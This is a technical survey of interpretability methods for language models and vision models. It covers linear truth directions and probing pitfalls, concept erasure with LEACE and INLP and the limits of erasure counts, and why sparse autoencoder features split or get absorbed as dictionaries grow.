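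The proofs allow probes of any shape, whereas CCS trains a linear one. A linear probe can still fit practically any property of 600 training questions in 4,096 dimensions, by Cover's count. Testing the probe on new questions would rule out only properties that the model does not represent, such as the parity of the letter count.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding such properties. They appended either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla-70B. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% for CCS and for two other unsupervised methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering. PCA and clustering sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting values. When the prompt instead included the opinion of someone called Alice, all three methods predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

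In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the question, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answer on company questions, while the other methods mostly gave the right topic. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not track Alice's beliefs. In the version where Alice stated an opinion, a probe could instead detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

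The critique does not settle whether the model represents the right answer. Within the larger groups formed by the added word, the reviews still formed visible groups by sentiment, and logistic regression trained on labels worked well throughout. CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that their results come mostly from the paired statements and that the consistency condition adds little.

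### When many directions are an artifact

Sampling noise can lead researchers to find different truth directions in different datasets, even if the model has only one. Researchers who find these differences often conclude that the model has several notions of truth.

Suppose there is exactly one truth direction. The centres of the true and false activations are a distance $\delta$ apart, and every coordinate has independent noise with variance one. An average over $n$ examples has variance $1/n$ in each coordinate, so a mean difference has variance $2/n$. Over $d$ coordinates, the noise adds about $2d/n$ to the squared length of the estimate. Two independent estimates share the true part, with squared length $\delta^2$, while their noise parts are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine is therefore about

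$$\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+2d/n}.$$

When $\delta=3$, the ideal classifier is right 93% of the time. With that $\delta$ and $d=4{,}096$, the expected cosine between two teams' estimates is 0.10 if each team has 100 examples per class, 0.52 with 1,000 and 0.92 with 10,000. Teams with 100 true and 100 false statements each would therefore get almost perpendicular directions, even if both were estimating the same one.

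This can happen even when accuracy is high. At $n=100$, a larger separation of about 6 would give estimates that classify new statements with 95% accuracy, but their expected cosine would be only 0.30.

Real separations can be much larger. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) measured separations of 33 to 61 between harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With 256 prompts per class, directions from two halves of the data had cosines of 0.98 to 0.99, so noise could not make such directions look perpendicular.

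The practical remedy is to split each dataset in half, estimate the direction in each half, and use the cosine between the two estimates as the ceiling for comparisons with other datasets. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) does this for directions estimated from patient data. The ceiling varies greatly with the method and the data. In one model tested in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), mean differences from two halves of the English data had a cosine of 0.858, while logistic probes had 0.516. For Yoruba, the figures were 0.105 and −0.016. A comparison between English and Yoruba in that model would show little agreement even if the two languages shared a direction.

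In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the displacement from wrong to right answers over about 50 questions per task in five models. The tasks were science questions, school biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. No cosine between the average displacements for different tasks exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17. They conclude that models keep different kinds of correctness in nearly independent subspaces.

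They also report $s$, the length of the average displacement divided by the typical standard deviation of one coordinate. This gives a rough ceiling of $1-d/(Ns^2)$ on the cosine between tasks, for $N$ questions and $d$ dimensions. With $s=11.2$ and 4,096 dimensions, the ceiling for Llama-3.1-8B is about 0.35, and the largest cosine between tasks was 0.10. For Qwen-2.5-7B the ceiling is about 0.68, and the largest cosine was 0.31. So noise probably accounts for only part of the apparent independence. It may account for less than these ceilings suggest, because $s$ barely changed when Armstrong and colleagues doubled the number of questions in two smaller models, whereas the formula predicts a clear drop.

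Transfer between datasets is better evidence. In the two smaller Qwen and Gemma models, the direction from science questions beat ordinary scoring by about 20 percentage points on biology, but by only 5 and 13 points on TruthfulQA. Directions from TruthfulQA itself gained about 40 points on TruthfulQA. The science direction is equally noisy in both tests, so noise can't explain its much smaller gain on TruthfulQA.

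Changing the prompt can also produce real disagreement between directions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares text framed as an evaluation with text framed as real use. Two directions from the same wording but different items had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.3749.

### Negation

Algebra does not guarantee that a direction will work on new kinds of sentence, so whether it does is informative. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini fitted a direction to affirmative statements and got an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements. On negated statements the AUROC was 0.079, meaning the direction nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. A direction that tracked whether two things go together would behave this way, because "Paris" and "France" still go together in the false statement "Paris is not in France".

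Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such failures with a two-dimensional subspace. Let $t_A$ be the mean difference for affirmative statements and $t_N$ the one for negated statements. Up to scale, the general truth direction and the polarity direction are

$$t_G=t_A+t_N,\qquad t_P=t_A-t_N.$$

The general direction, $t_G$, should separate true statements from false ones whether they are affirmative or negated, while the polarity direction separates them in opposite ways for the two kinds. In Vicidomini's test, $t_G$ reached 0.954 on the negated statements. *Truth is Universal* reports the same structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and a classifier based on this structure reached 94% accuracy on simple statements.

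Part of this account is also true by construction, because any two nonparallel vectors span a plane, and their sum and difference span the same plane. The algebra does not guarantee that $t_G$ will separate true from false statements about facts left out of the fitting, or that other kinds of sentence need no third direction.

Vicidomini also recovered $t_P$ without labels for which statements were negated. The strongest direction in a mixed set of pairs had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$. This result follows almost entirely from the cosine of −0.415 between $t_A$ and $t_N$. The method ignores the sign of each pair's difference. If both kinds of pair are equally common and their differences are equally long, it gives $t_A-t_N$ a weight of $1+0.415$ and $t_A+t_N$ a weight of $1-0.415$. With a cosine of +0.415, the method would have ranked the general truth direction, $t_A+t_N$, first.

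The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on such statements, but up to layer 10 they had an AUROC near zero on the negated versions. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 0.33. In the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. The two-dimensional description therefore seems to apply to a stage in the model's processing.

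Probes also generalize better to negated statements in more capable models. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B and worked for all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They used a lenient criterion, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. They also used one layer per model, so some of the difference may come from how far each model's processing had progressed by that layer. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar trend with scale. For statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B but in a common direction in the 70B model.

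### Other tasks and other kinds of truth

Probes trained on simple facts about cities transfer well to negated and combined statements in later layers, but less well to statements that require counting. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a country and tested it on lists of five. Its AUROC was 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. A probe trained on arithmetic with one operation reached 0.96 on city facts but did poorly on arithmetic with two or three operations. The harder statements were also longer, and the largest model had nine billion parameters, so part of the failure may come from length or from the limits of small models.

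Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, at detecting when the model changed its answer to please the user. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every type. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that poor transfer doesn't disprove a general one. A probe trained on one domain may mix the general direction with a specific one that makes it less accurate on other domains.

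The success of joint training does not prove that the model has a general truth direction. In the geography and arithmetic example, $u_1+u_2$ separates true from false statements on both topics even though the model has no shared truth feature. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction only by what can be read from it, and $u_1+u_2$ meets that definition. Cho and colleagues report a similar gain. Their probes scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on datasets they were not trained on, and joint training raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91.

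A probe can show that the model itself has a shared variable only if it works on a domain left out of its training. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is evidence of this sort, and it makes a shared signal for plainly stated claims quite credible, at least in larger models and later layers. The evidence does not support extending this conclusion to everything people call truth.

The directions specific to each category of fact may also be real. Vicidomini fitted a direction to each category in fourteen models and compared the angles between these directions across models. All 91 pairs of models agreed to some extent, and the average agreement was 0.798 after a correction for noise. Independent sampling errors would not produce such agreement, but shared wording might, because every model was given the same sentences. Random networks given those sentences would be a useful comparison.

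### Truth as a cone

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Directions to Cones* that several directions control a model's answers about simple facts. For a chosen $k$ from 1 to 5, they search for $k$ perpendicular vectors that each make the model answer "Yes" to false statements when added and "No" to true ones when removed. A penalty discourages changes to unrelated replies. They then test random vectors from the cone formed by all combinations of these $k$ vectors with no negative coefficients. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answers switched 100% of the time for every $k$. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% for two vectors to 53.7% for three and 27.1% for five.

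The researcher chooses the number of vectors, $k$, and the method forces them to be perpendicular, so finding five perpendicular vectors is not a discovery about the model. Five such vectors can all have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ with a single axis $r$, so adding enough of any one of them moves an activation along $r$.

Removal is a harder test because taking out one of these vectors would remove only a fifth of an activation that lay along $r$. The high switching rates are therefore some evidence for more than one axis, although removing a vector can have a larger effect if activations also have a large constant component along it. The cone may also reflect the answer more than truth, because the search rewards the words "Yes" and "No".

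### How a truth signal could arise

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* also traces how its one-layer model learns to separate true from false. Each training sequence contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, for example "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". The attributes are either both correct or both random.

The network first memorises the facts. Later, each subject adds its expected attribute to the activation and subtracts itself, while each attribute adds its matching subject and subtracts itself. If the subject and attribute match, these contributions largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. A linear probe cannot separate the classes by length alone, and the paper proves that no plane separates true from false without a normalisation step. Normalisation rescales all vectors to the same length, which enlarges the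 other components of the short ones, so that a plane can separate the two classes.

Real text has some of the required structure. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if errors were independent. The effect is small in absolute terms, because only about 2% of the events were false.

In this model, the true attribute is the one that most often follows the subject in training. The mechanism compares a stated attribute with a memorised one, so there is good reason to expect a common signal for recalled facts. This reasoning does not cover sums or counts that the model has to work out, and the probes of Poulis and colleagues transferred worst on those statements.

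## Does removing a concept with a few directions show that it is low-dimensional?

Another way to measure how many dimensions a concept takes up in a model is to erase the concept and count the directions deleted. The count depends greatly on the method. To remove part of speech from BERT's activations, *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) deleted 17 dimensions with its own method. An older method deleted 360 and still left some of the information behind. The 17 follows from the number of part-of-speech tags, which is 18. The older method reached 360 by deleting 18 directions in each of 20 rounds.

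### The equal-means theorem

Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. Beating a constant guess means having a lower expected loss under some loss that is convex in the classifier's score, such as the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises.

Suppose first that the classes have the same average activation. Take any linear score $\theta\cdot h+b$ and replace each activation with the average of its class. Since the loss is convex, averaging the scores within a class cannot raise the expected loss (Jensen's inequality). The classes share one average, so every example now gets the same score, and the original classifier did no better than this constant guess.

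Now suppose that the averages differ. For a yes/no label $y$ with a share $p$ of positives, start from a logistic classifier that has $\theta=0$ and always outputs $p$. The gradient of its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)\,h]=-p(1-p)(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}),$$

which is not zero, so a small step along the mean difference lowers the loss.

To hide a yes/no concept from linear classifiers, an edit only has to remove the difference between the two class averages, $\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$. This difference is a single vector, so removing one direction is always enough. With $k$ classes, the differences between the class averages and the overall average sum to zero when weighted by class size, so at most $k-1$ of them are linearly independent, and removing $k-1$ directions is always enough.

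The argument doesn't depend on the network, so deleting one direction also erases a "concept" whose labels were assigned by coin toss from the sample used to fit the edit. In the earlier model with separate truth directions for geography ($u_1$) and arithmetic ($u_2$), removing $u_1+u_2$ closes the gap on a mixed set of statements. A model with a thousand truth directions would give the same result. Linear erasure with one direction is therefore not evidence that a concept is one-dimensional, because its success is an artifact of the method.

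The theorem does not cover accuracy, because the error rate is not a convex loss. Suppose three quarters of true statements score 1 and the rest score −3, while three quarters of false statements score −1 and the rest score 3. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing from the scores, but labeling every statement with a positive score "true" and the others "false" is right 75% of the time.

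### The LEACE formula

Many edits equalise the averages. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least:

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}P\,W\,(h-\mu).$$

LEACE subtracts the overall average $\mu$ from the activation and multiplies the result by the whitening matrix $W$, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then uses $P$ to project onto the whitened directions that correlate with the labels, undoes the whitening with $W^{+}$, and subtracts the result from the original activation.

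For a yes/no label and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, write $\delta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$ and $\theta=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The formula then simplifies to

$$r(h)=h-\frac{\theta\cdot(h-\mu)}{\theta\cdot\delta}\,\delta.$$

So LEACE measures the concept along the covariance-corrected mean difference and subtracts it along the plain one.

How much other information survives the edit is an empirical finding. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The theorem guarantees that logistic regression can no longer learn gender from the data used to fit the eraser, but not that the drop in profession accuracy will be this small.

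### What nonlinear classifiers can still read

In the model with two truth directions, removing $u_1+u_2$ moves true statements about geography to $(u_1-u_2)/2$ and true statements about arithmetic to the opposite point, $(u_2-u_1)/2$. False statements about each topic land where true statements about the other topic do. A nonlinear classifier that can also detect the topic can still read truth almost as well as before.

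In practice, nonlinear classifiers can often recover an erased concept when linear classifiers mostly can't. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to visible attributes of faces, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. On new images, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model. Small neural networks reached between 0.863 and 0.903.

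Hiding a concept from nonlinear classifiers can require removing many more dimensions than hiding it from linear ones. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a projection that makes the classes' whole distributions match, not only their averages. For gender in BERT's activations for biographies, one of their projections removed 618 of the 768 dimensions, leaving 150. A nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% that a constant guess achieves, while accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Removing one dimension is enough to hide gender from linear classifiers.

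### Iterative null-space projection

The older method that took 360 dimensions can lead to the opposite error, where a simple concept seems to need many dimensions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it as iterative null-space projection (INLP). It trains a linear probe $w$, deletes the component of every activation along $w$,

$$h\leftarrow h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\|w\|^{2}}\,w,$$

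and trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats this until new probes do no better than chance. Several rounds are usually necessary, and *Null It Out* explains this by saying that several directions can each partly capture the concept.

The equal-means theorem suggests a simpler explanation. Deleting $w$ closes the gap between the averages only if $w$ points along the mean difference. A trained probe usually doesn't, because it tilts to avoid unrelated variation, so each round leaves part of the gap for the next probe. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one projection along the mean difference hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Most of INLP's other effects on the word vectors appeared after linear classifiers could no longer predict gender.

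Some researchers nevertheless take the number of rounds as the dimension of the concept. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) applied a closely related procedure to large video models. After they removed about 20 directions, their probes could no longer tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. To make probes fail on a ball's direction of motion, they had to remove 40 to 50 directions, and up to 80 near the output. They take these counts as evidence that the models spread physical variables over many dimensions, whereas a physics engine would keep a few compact variables.

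### A label with one direction and a count of two

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, give a counterexample in two dimensions. Let $S$ and $N$ be independent standard normal variables, let the label be the sign of $S$, and let the activation be

$$h=(S+aN,\;N)$$

for a fixed number $a$. The direction $(1,-a)$ recovers $S$ exactly, because $(S+aN)-aN=S$. So one direction carries the label whatever the value of $a$.

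Suppose the iterative procedure uses a least-squares probe and unlimited data. The probe points along $(1,-a)$. The gap between the class averages points along $(1,0)$, because $N$ has the same average in both classes. When $a=0$, the two directions coincide, so deleting the probe's direction leaves only $N$, and the count is one.

When $a\neq0$, the deletion leaves the line perpendicular to $(1,-a)$. Along it, the activation is proportional to

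$$aS+(1+a^{2})N.$$

What remains still contains $S$, so a second probe can read the label. Deleting the second direction leaves nothing, so the count is two directions. But setting the first coordinate to zero would have erased the label in one step for every $a$.

The share of the label's variance that a linear predictor can still explain after the first deletion is

$$R^{2}=\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{a^{2}}{a^{2}+(1+a^{2})^{2}}.$$

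Before the deletion it is $2/\pi$, or about 64%. The remainder is about 13% at $a=1$, its maximum, and only 0.6% at $a=0.1$. A practical stopping rule would miss a remainder that small, so the exact count can rise from one to two with almost no visible effect.

Changing $a$ only rewrites the same information in different coordinates. Adjusting the next layer's weights to match would keep the network's outputs the same. The count therefore cannot be a property of what the network computes.

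The gap can be larger than one. In another example, the target depends on two of eight coordinates, and the procedure deletes one direction at a time. Jin and colleagues counted two directions in the original coordinates. After each of 200 random distortions that stretched some directions at least three times as much as others, they counted all eight.

### Finite data and real video features

Jin and colleagues also applied Joseph and colleagues' published procedure to synthetic data with a known answer. A probe predicts the sine and cosine of an angle from four-dimensional activations, in which two of the dimensions are noise. Each round deletes the two directions that the probe uses. A round counts if the probe explains at least 10% of the variance in held-out data with an average error of at most 80 degrees.

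With 4,000 samples, the count was one in all 20 runs, both at $a=0$ and with weak mixing at $a=0.25$. For the five values of $a$ from 0.5 to 2, it was at least two in every run. At $a=1$ it averaged 5.75, even with runs capped at eight rounds. Each round deletes two directions, so that is more than eleven directions on average in a four-dimensional space. This is possible because later rounds can revisit directions that earlier rounds deleted.

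The comparison is less reliable with small samples. With 500 samples, 45% of the runs passed a second round even at $a=0$, where one round should be enough.

Jin and colleagues ran a test on real activations from V-JEPA 2, one of the video models in the physics study, using photographs in which a hand did or did not touch an object. They applied five invertible distortions to the activations, which stretched some directions up to ten times as much as others. Before any deletion, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.822 in both the original and the distorted coordinates. After ten deletions, newly trained probes averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the distorted ones. Probes in the distorted coordinates scored higher in all 25 comparisons.

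Rotations alone made no difference in a related test, as expected, because they preserve angles. The distortions are a stress test. The experiment does not estimate how many dimensions hand contact takes up.

### When the count is stable

The procedure deletes a direction by keeping only what is perpendicular to it, and stretching the space changes which vectors are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues prove that the sequence of deletions stays the same if the definition of "perpendicular" changes along with the coordinates. If an activation $h$, written as a row, becomes $hA$, then the matrix $G$ that defines lengths and angles for probe weights must become $A^{\top}GA$. The probe, its penalty and its rule for breaking ties must also transform consistently.

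The covariance matrix of the activations transforms in this way automatically, so it is a natural choice for $G$. With this choice, the count in the eight-dimensional example was two under every distortion. On the V-JEPA 2 features, the AUROC after ten deletions was 0.518 no matter how strongly the coordinates were stretched.

But this choice makes the count much less informative. With unlimited data, a least-squares probe for a yes/no label points along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Deleting that direction under the covariance metric subtracts along $\delta$, which is the LEACE edit. This single deletion closes the gap between the class means, so the count is one for every yes/no label that a linear probe can read, and its stability again follows only from the number of classes.

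One could reasonably reply that a network's own coordinates are not arbitrary, since training produced them and interventions take place in them. Jin and colleagues accept the geometry of those coordinates as something to study, provided that researchers declare it. They also do not dispute the physics study's other evidence. Pushing activations along one probe direction left the decoded direction of motion more than 80 degrees off target, while pushing along all the probe directions brought the error below half a degree. This is evidence about controlling a readout in the model's own coordinates, but it does not establish a dimension that is independent of coordinates.

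### Leakage from finite samples

Even when one direction is enough in principle, researchers have to estimate it. Jin and colleagues drew points from a standard normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions and labelled them by the sign of the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero reduced a newly trained probe to an AUROC of 0.499. Removing the mean-difference direction instead left an AUROC of 0.881 when it was estimated from 100 samples, and 0.572 even with 8,000.

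The noise formula for mean differences explains why. The true gap between the means has length 1.6. Deleting the direction estimated from 100 samples removes only about 6% of the gap's squared length, while deleting the one estimated from 8,000 samples removes about 83%. The remaining signal is due to sampling error, so it isn't evidence that the concept has a second direction.

Testing an eraser on the data used to fit it makes erasure look complete, whether or not it holds on new data. The class averages are exactly equal in the fitting data, so a linear probe trained and scored on them has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, as He, Li and colleagues point out. A sound check needs separate samples for fitting the eraser, training the new probe and scoring that probe.

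Sampling error doesn't fully explain INLP's high counts. Ravfogel, who helped develop the method, noted in an online comment that it has to remove many dimensions before probes fail even on its own training data. The tilt of the probes can cause high counts without sampling error, as the example with $S$ and $N$ shows.

### Amnesic probing and its random control

Erasure can also test whether a model uses a concept. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that erases a property, such as part of speech, and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting words. Almost any damage to the activations could make it worse, so the method includes a control that deletes the same number of random directions.

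Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test on BERT with three erasers. Mean projection deletes one mean-difference direction per class. Without any erasure, BERT predicted 94.1% of the words correctly. These are the accuracies afterwards, in per cent:

| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | Mean projection | Random control for mean projection | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
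|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

INLP made 779 deletions for grammatical relations and 765 for fine part of speech, in activations with only 768 dimensions. This destroyed nearly everything in the activations, and random deletions did even more damage, so the drop to 8.7% is not evidence that BERT relies on grammatical relations. The original experiment gave a clearer result for fine part of speech, 12.3% after INLP and 56.5% after random deletions, but INLP needed more deletions when the experiment was repeated. With mean projection and LEACE, erasing the property did more damage than the random control in all three cases.

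For these gentler erasers, though, deleting random directions is a weak control. Twelve random directions out of 768 account for about 1.6% of the variance on average, so deleting them has little effect, and deleting almost any directions that the model uses would do more damage. Jin and colleagues' study of visual features adds the stricter nulls described earlier, which match the variance of the erased directions or repeat the procedure on shuffled labels.

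The size of the effect also depends on the eraser. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an eraser that gives the same linear guarantee but ignores correlations between coordinates. Random deletions left the loss at 0.69. They attribute the difference to damage to other information, which a researcher using only the second eraser would have mistaken for reliance on part of speech.

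The layer where the effect appears strongest can also depend on the erasure method. When BERT was edited one layer at a time, LEACE did the most damage at layer 11 and INLP at layer 6.

### Equal averages can hide unequal groups

An eraser can equalise the overall averages but leave them unequal within every group. He, Li and colleagues consider a hospital that shares activations from chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In their dataset, 88% of images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without one.

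Let $q$ be the share of images with pneumothorax. Let $c_1$ be the covariance between the activation and the presence of a tube among those images, and $c_0$ the same covariance among the rest. The overall covariance is

$$(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(m_1-m_0),$$

where $m_1-m_0$ is the gap between the average activations of the two groups, and $\rho_1-\rho_0$ is the difference in how often tubes occur in them. LEACE makes the total zero. If the averages still differ between images with and without pneumothorax, the last term is not zero, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ cannot both be zero. A linear classifier can then still detect the tube in at least one group.

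After LEACE, the activations passed two common checks. A linear probe on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Attackers who saw only the activations of new images reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But attackers who also knew the diagnosis still detected tubes among patients with the same diagnosis at an AUROC of 0.771, while linear attackers reached 0.606.

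Sampling error explains only part of these figures. When He, Li and colleagues fitted LEACE to the same activations that the hospital releases, linear attackers still reached 0.564 in one group and 0.530 in the other.

Their alternative equalises the averages within each group, which takes up to two directions instead of one. The number rose because the researchers asked for linear erasure in two groups, not because the tube became more complicated. The alternative also does less harm to the permitted task. A linear detector for pneumothorax had an AUROC of 0.907 before erasure, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the alternative. It did not stop nonlinear attackers, and detection of tubes within groups stayed at 0.767.

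The same problem weakens negative results in amnesic probing. In the model with two truth directions, erasing truth from the mixed statements leaves about 70% of the original gap between true and false statements within each topic. If the model's predictions did not change, that might be because enough information about truth remained for the model to use.

### What an erasure experiment can establish

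Jin and colleagues recommend that reports of an erasure count state the metric, the probe's loss and penalty, the covariance estimate, the sample and the stopping rule. Reports should also state the classifier family, because nonlinear classifiers can still recover a lot of information after linear ones fail. One well-defined result is that, after ten deletions with logistic probes and ordinary Euclidean projection, new linear probes still detect hand contact with an AUROC of 0.665. Other researchers can repeat that measurement, and it involves no claim about how many dimensions hand contact has.

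Comparing direction counts between layers is risky even with a fixed procedure, because the covariance of the activations changes from layer to layer. In the physics study, the rise from 40 or 50 directions to 80 could reflect that change rather than a change in how widely the model spreads information about motion.

Erasure can support a claim of low dimension if it does something the algebra does not guarantee. If an edit removes three directions and nonlinear classifiers then fail on new data, both within groups and overall, everything those classifiers could detect depended on those three directions. The 618 dimensions that Saillenfest and Lemberger removed give an upper bound of this kind for gender in BERT, though a little gender information remained and they did not check within groups. A better erasure method might need to remove far fewer dimensions.

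Erasing a concept is evidence that the model uses it if performance drops more than it does under a matched control and mostly recovers when researchers put the labels back. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct grammatical relations back to BERT's erased activations. Word-prediction accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP, which had also removed information that the labels could not replace.

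## Why do features split when a sparse autoencoder grows?

The number of latents a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses for a concept depends on the size of its dictionary. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on the same small language model, which writes children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words in general, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

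### The training objective

An SAE computes its coefficients in one step, $z=\text{ReLU}(Wh+b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The reconstruction is $\hat h=\sum_i z_i d_i$, usually plus a constant vector. The standard loss, reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, is the average of

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

A latent is active, or fires, when $z_i>0$. The dictionary vectors usually have length one, because otherwise training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the vectors to match.

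TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients for each token. BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of $k$ per token across a batch. L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

Neither objective refers to the model's features, so both rely on the assumption that the true features give the sparsest accurate description of the activations. This assumption can fail in several ways.

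| Name | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A larger SAE replaces a general latent with several specific ones | A latent for punctuation marks becomes separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks |
| Absorption | A general latent stays silent in some cases, and a specific latent supplies the general direction there | A latent for words beginning with S does not fire on "short" |
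| Composition | One latent stands for a combination of separate features | "Red" and "triangle" become "red triangle" |
| Hedging | An SAE with too few latents mixes part of a correlated feature into a latent | A latent for the HTML attribute "rel" contains some of the direction for style sheets |

### Absorption by hand

Let $p$ be a unit direction for the parent feature "begins with S", and let $c$ be a perpendicular unit direction for the child feature "is the word *short*". The child never occurs without the parent. The activation is $p+c$ for "short" and $p$ for other words beginning with S.

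A dictionary that matches the underlying features has one latent for each, $d_1=p$ and $d_2=c$. Both latents fire with coefficient 1 on "short", so their activations sum to 2.

Now keep $d_1=p$ but let the child's latent point along both directions, $d_2=(p+c)/\sqrt2$. On "short" the SAE can set $z_1=0$ and $z_2=\sqrt2$, which gives

$$0\cdot p+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt2}=p+c.$$

The reconstruction is still perfect, but the summed activation is only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ and only one latent is active. For other words beginning with S, the summed activation is 1 under both dictionaries. The encoder can produce these coefficients with $z_1=\text{ReLU}((p-c)\cdot h)$ and $z_2=\text{ReLU}(\sqrt2\,c\cdot h)$.

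For any positive $\lambda$, the dictionary whose parent latent doesn't fire on "short" has a lower loss than the one whose parent latent does. Training can also reach it in small steps. If the child's vector is $c+\delta p$, rescaled to length one, the summed activation on "short" is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove a version without the rescaling, in which the sum falls from 2 to 1. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another feature. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, argue that the penalty and the TopK rule both favour absorption for this reason.

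The argument assumes that the child never occurs alone. Reconstructing $c$ by itself from the second dictionary would require $\sqrt2\,d_2-p$, and ReLU doesn't allow the negative coefficient on $p$.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with four planted features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made the second feature occur only with the first, keeping its frequency at 5% of activations. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's vector combined the directions of both features. Since the frequencies were the same in both runs, the co-occurrence must have caused this absorption.

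### Splitting without finer features

A larger dictionary can lower the loss by splitting latents even when the data contain no hierarchy. Suppose each activation is the sum of one of ten colour directions and one of ten shape directions, and all 20 are perpendicular unit vectors. These data have no separate feature for "red triangle" and no finer shades of red.

An SAE with 20 latents can match the planted features exactly, at a summed activation of 2 for every input. An SAE with 100 latents can have one for each combination of color and shape, which lowers the sum to $\sqrt2$ with no loss of accuracy. The smaller SAE's "red" latent then splits into "red triangle", "red square" and eight others in the larger SAE. These latents exist only because they make the code sparser, though someone comparing the two SAEs might conclude that the larger one had found finer concepts in the model.

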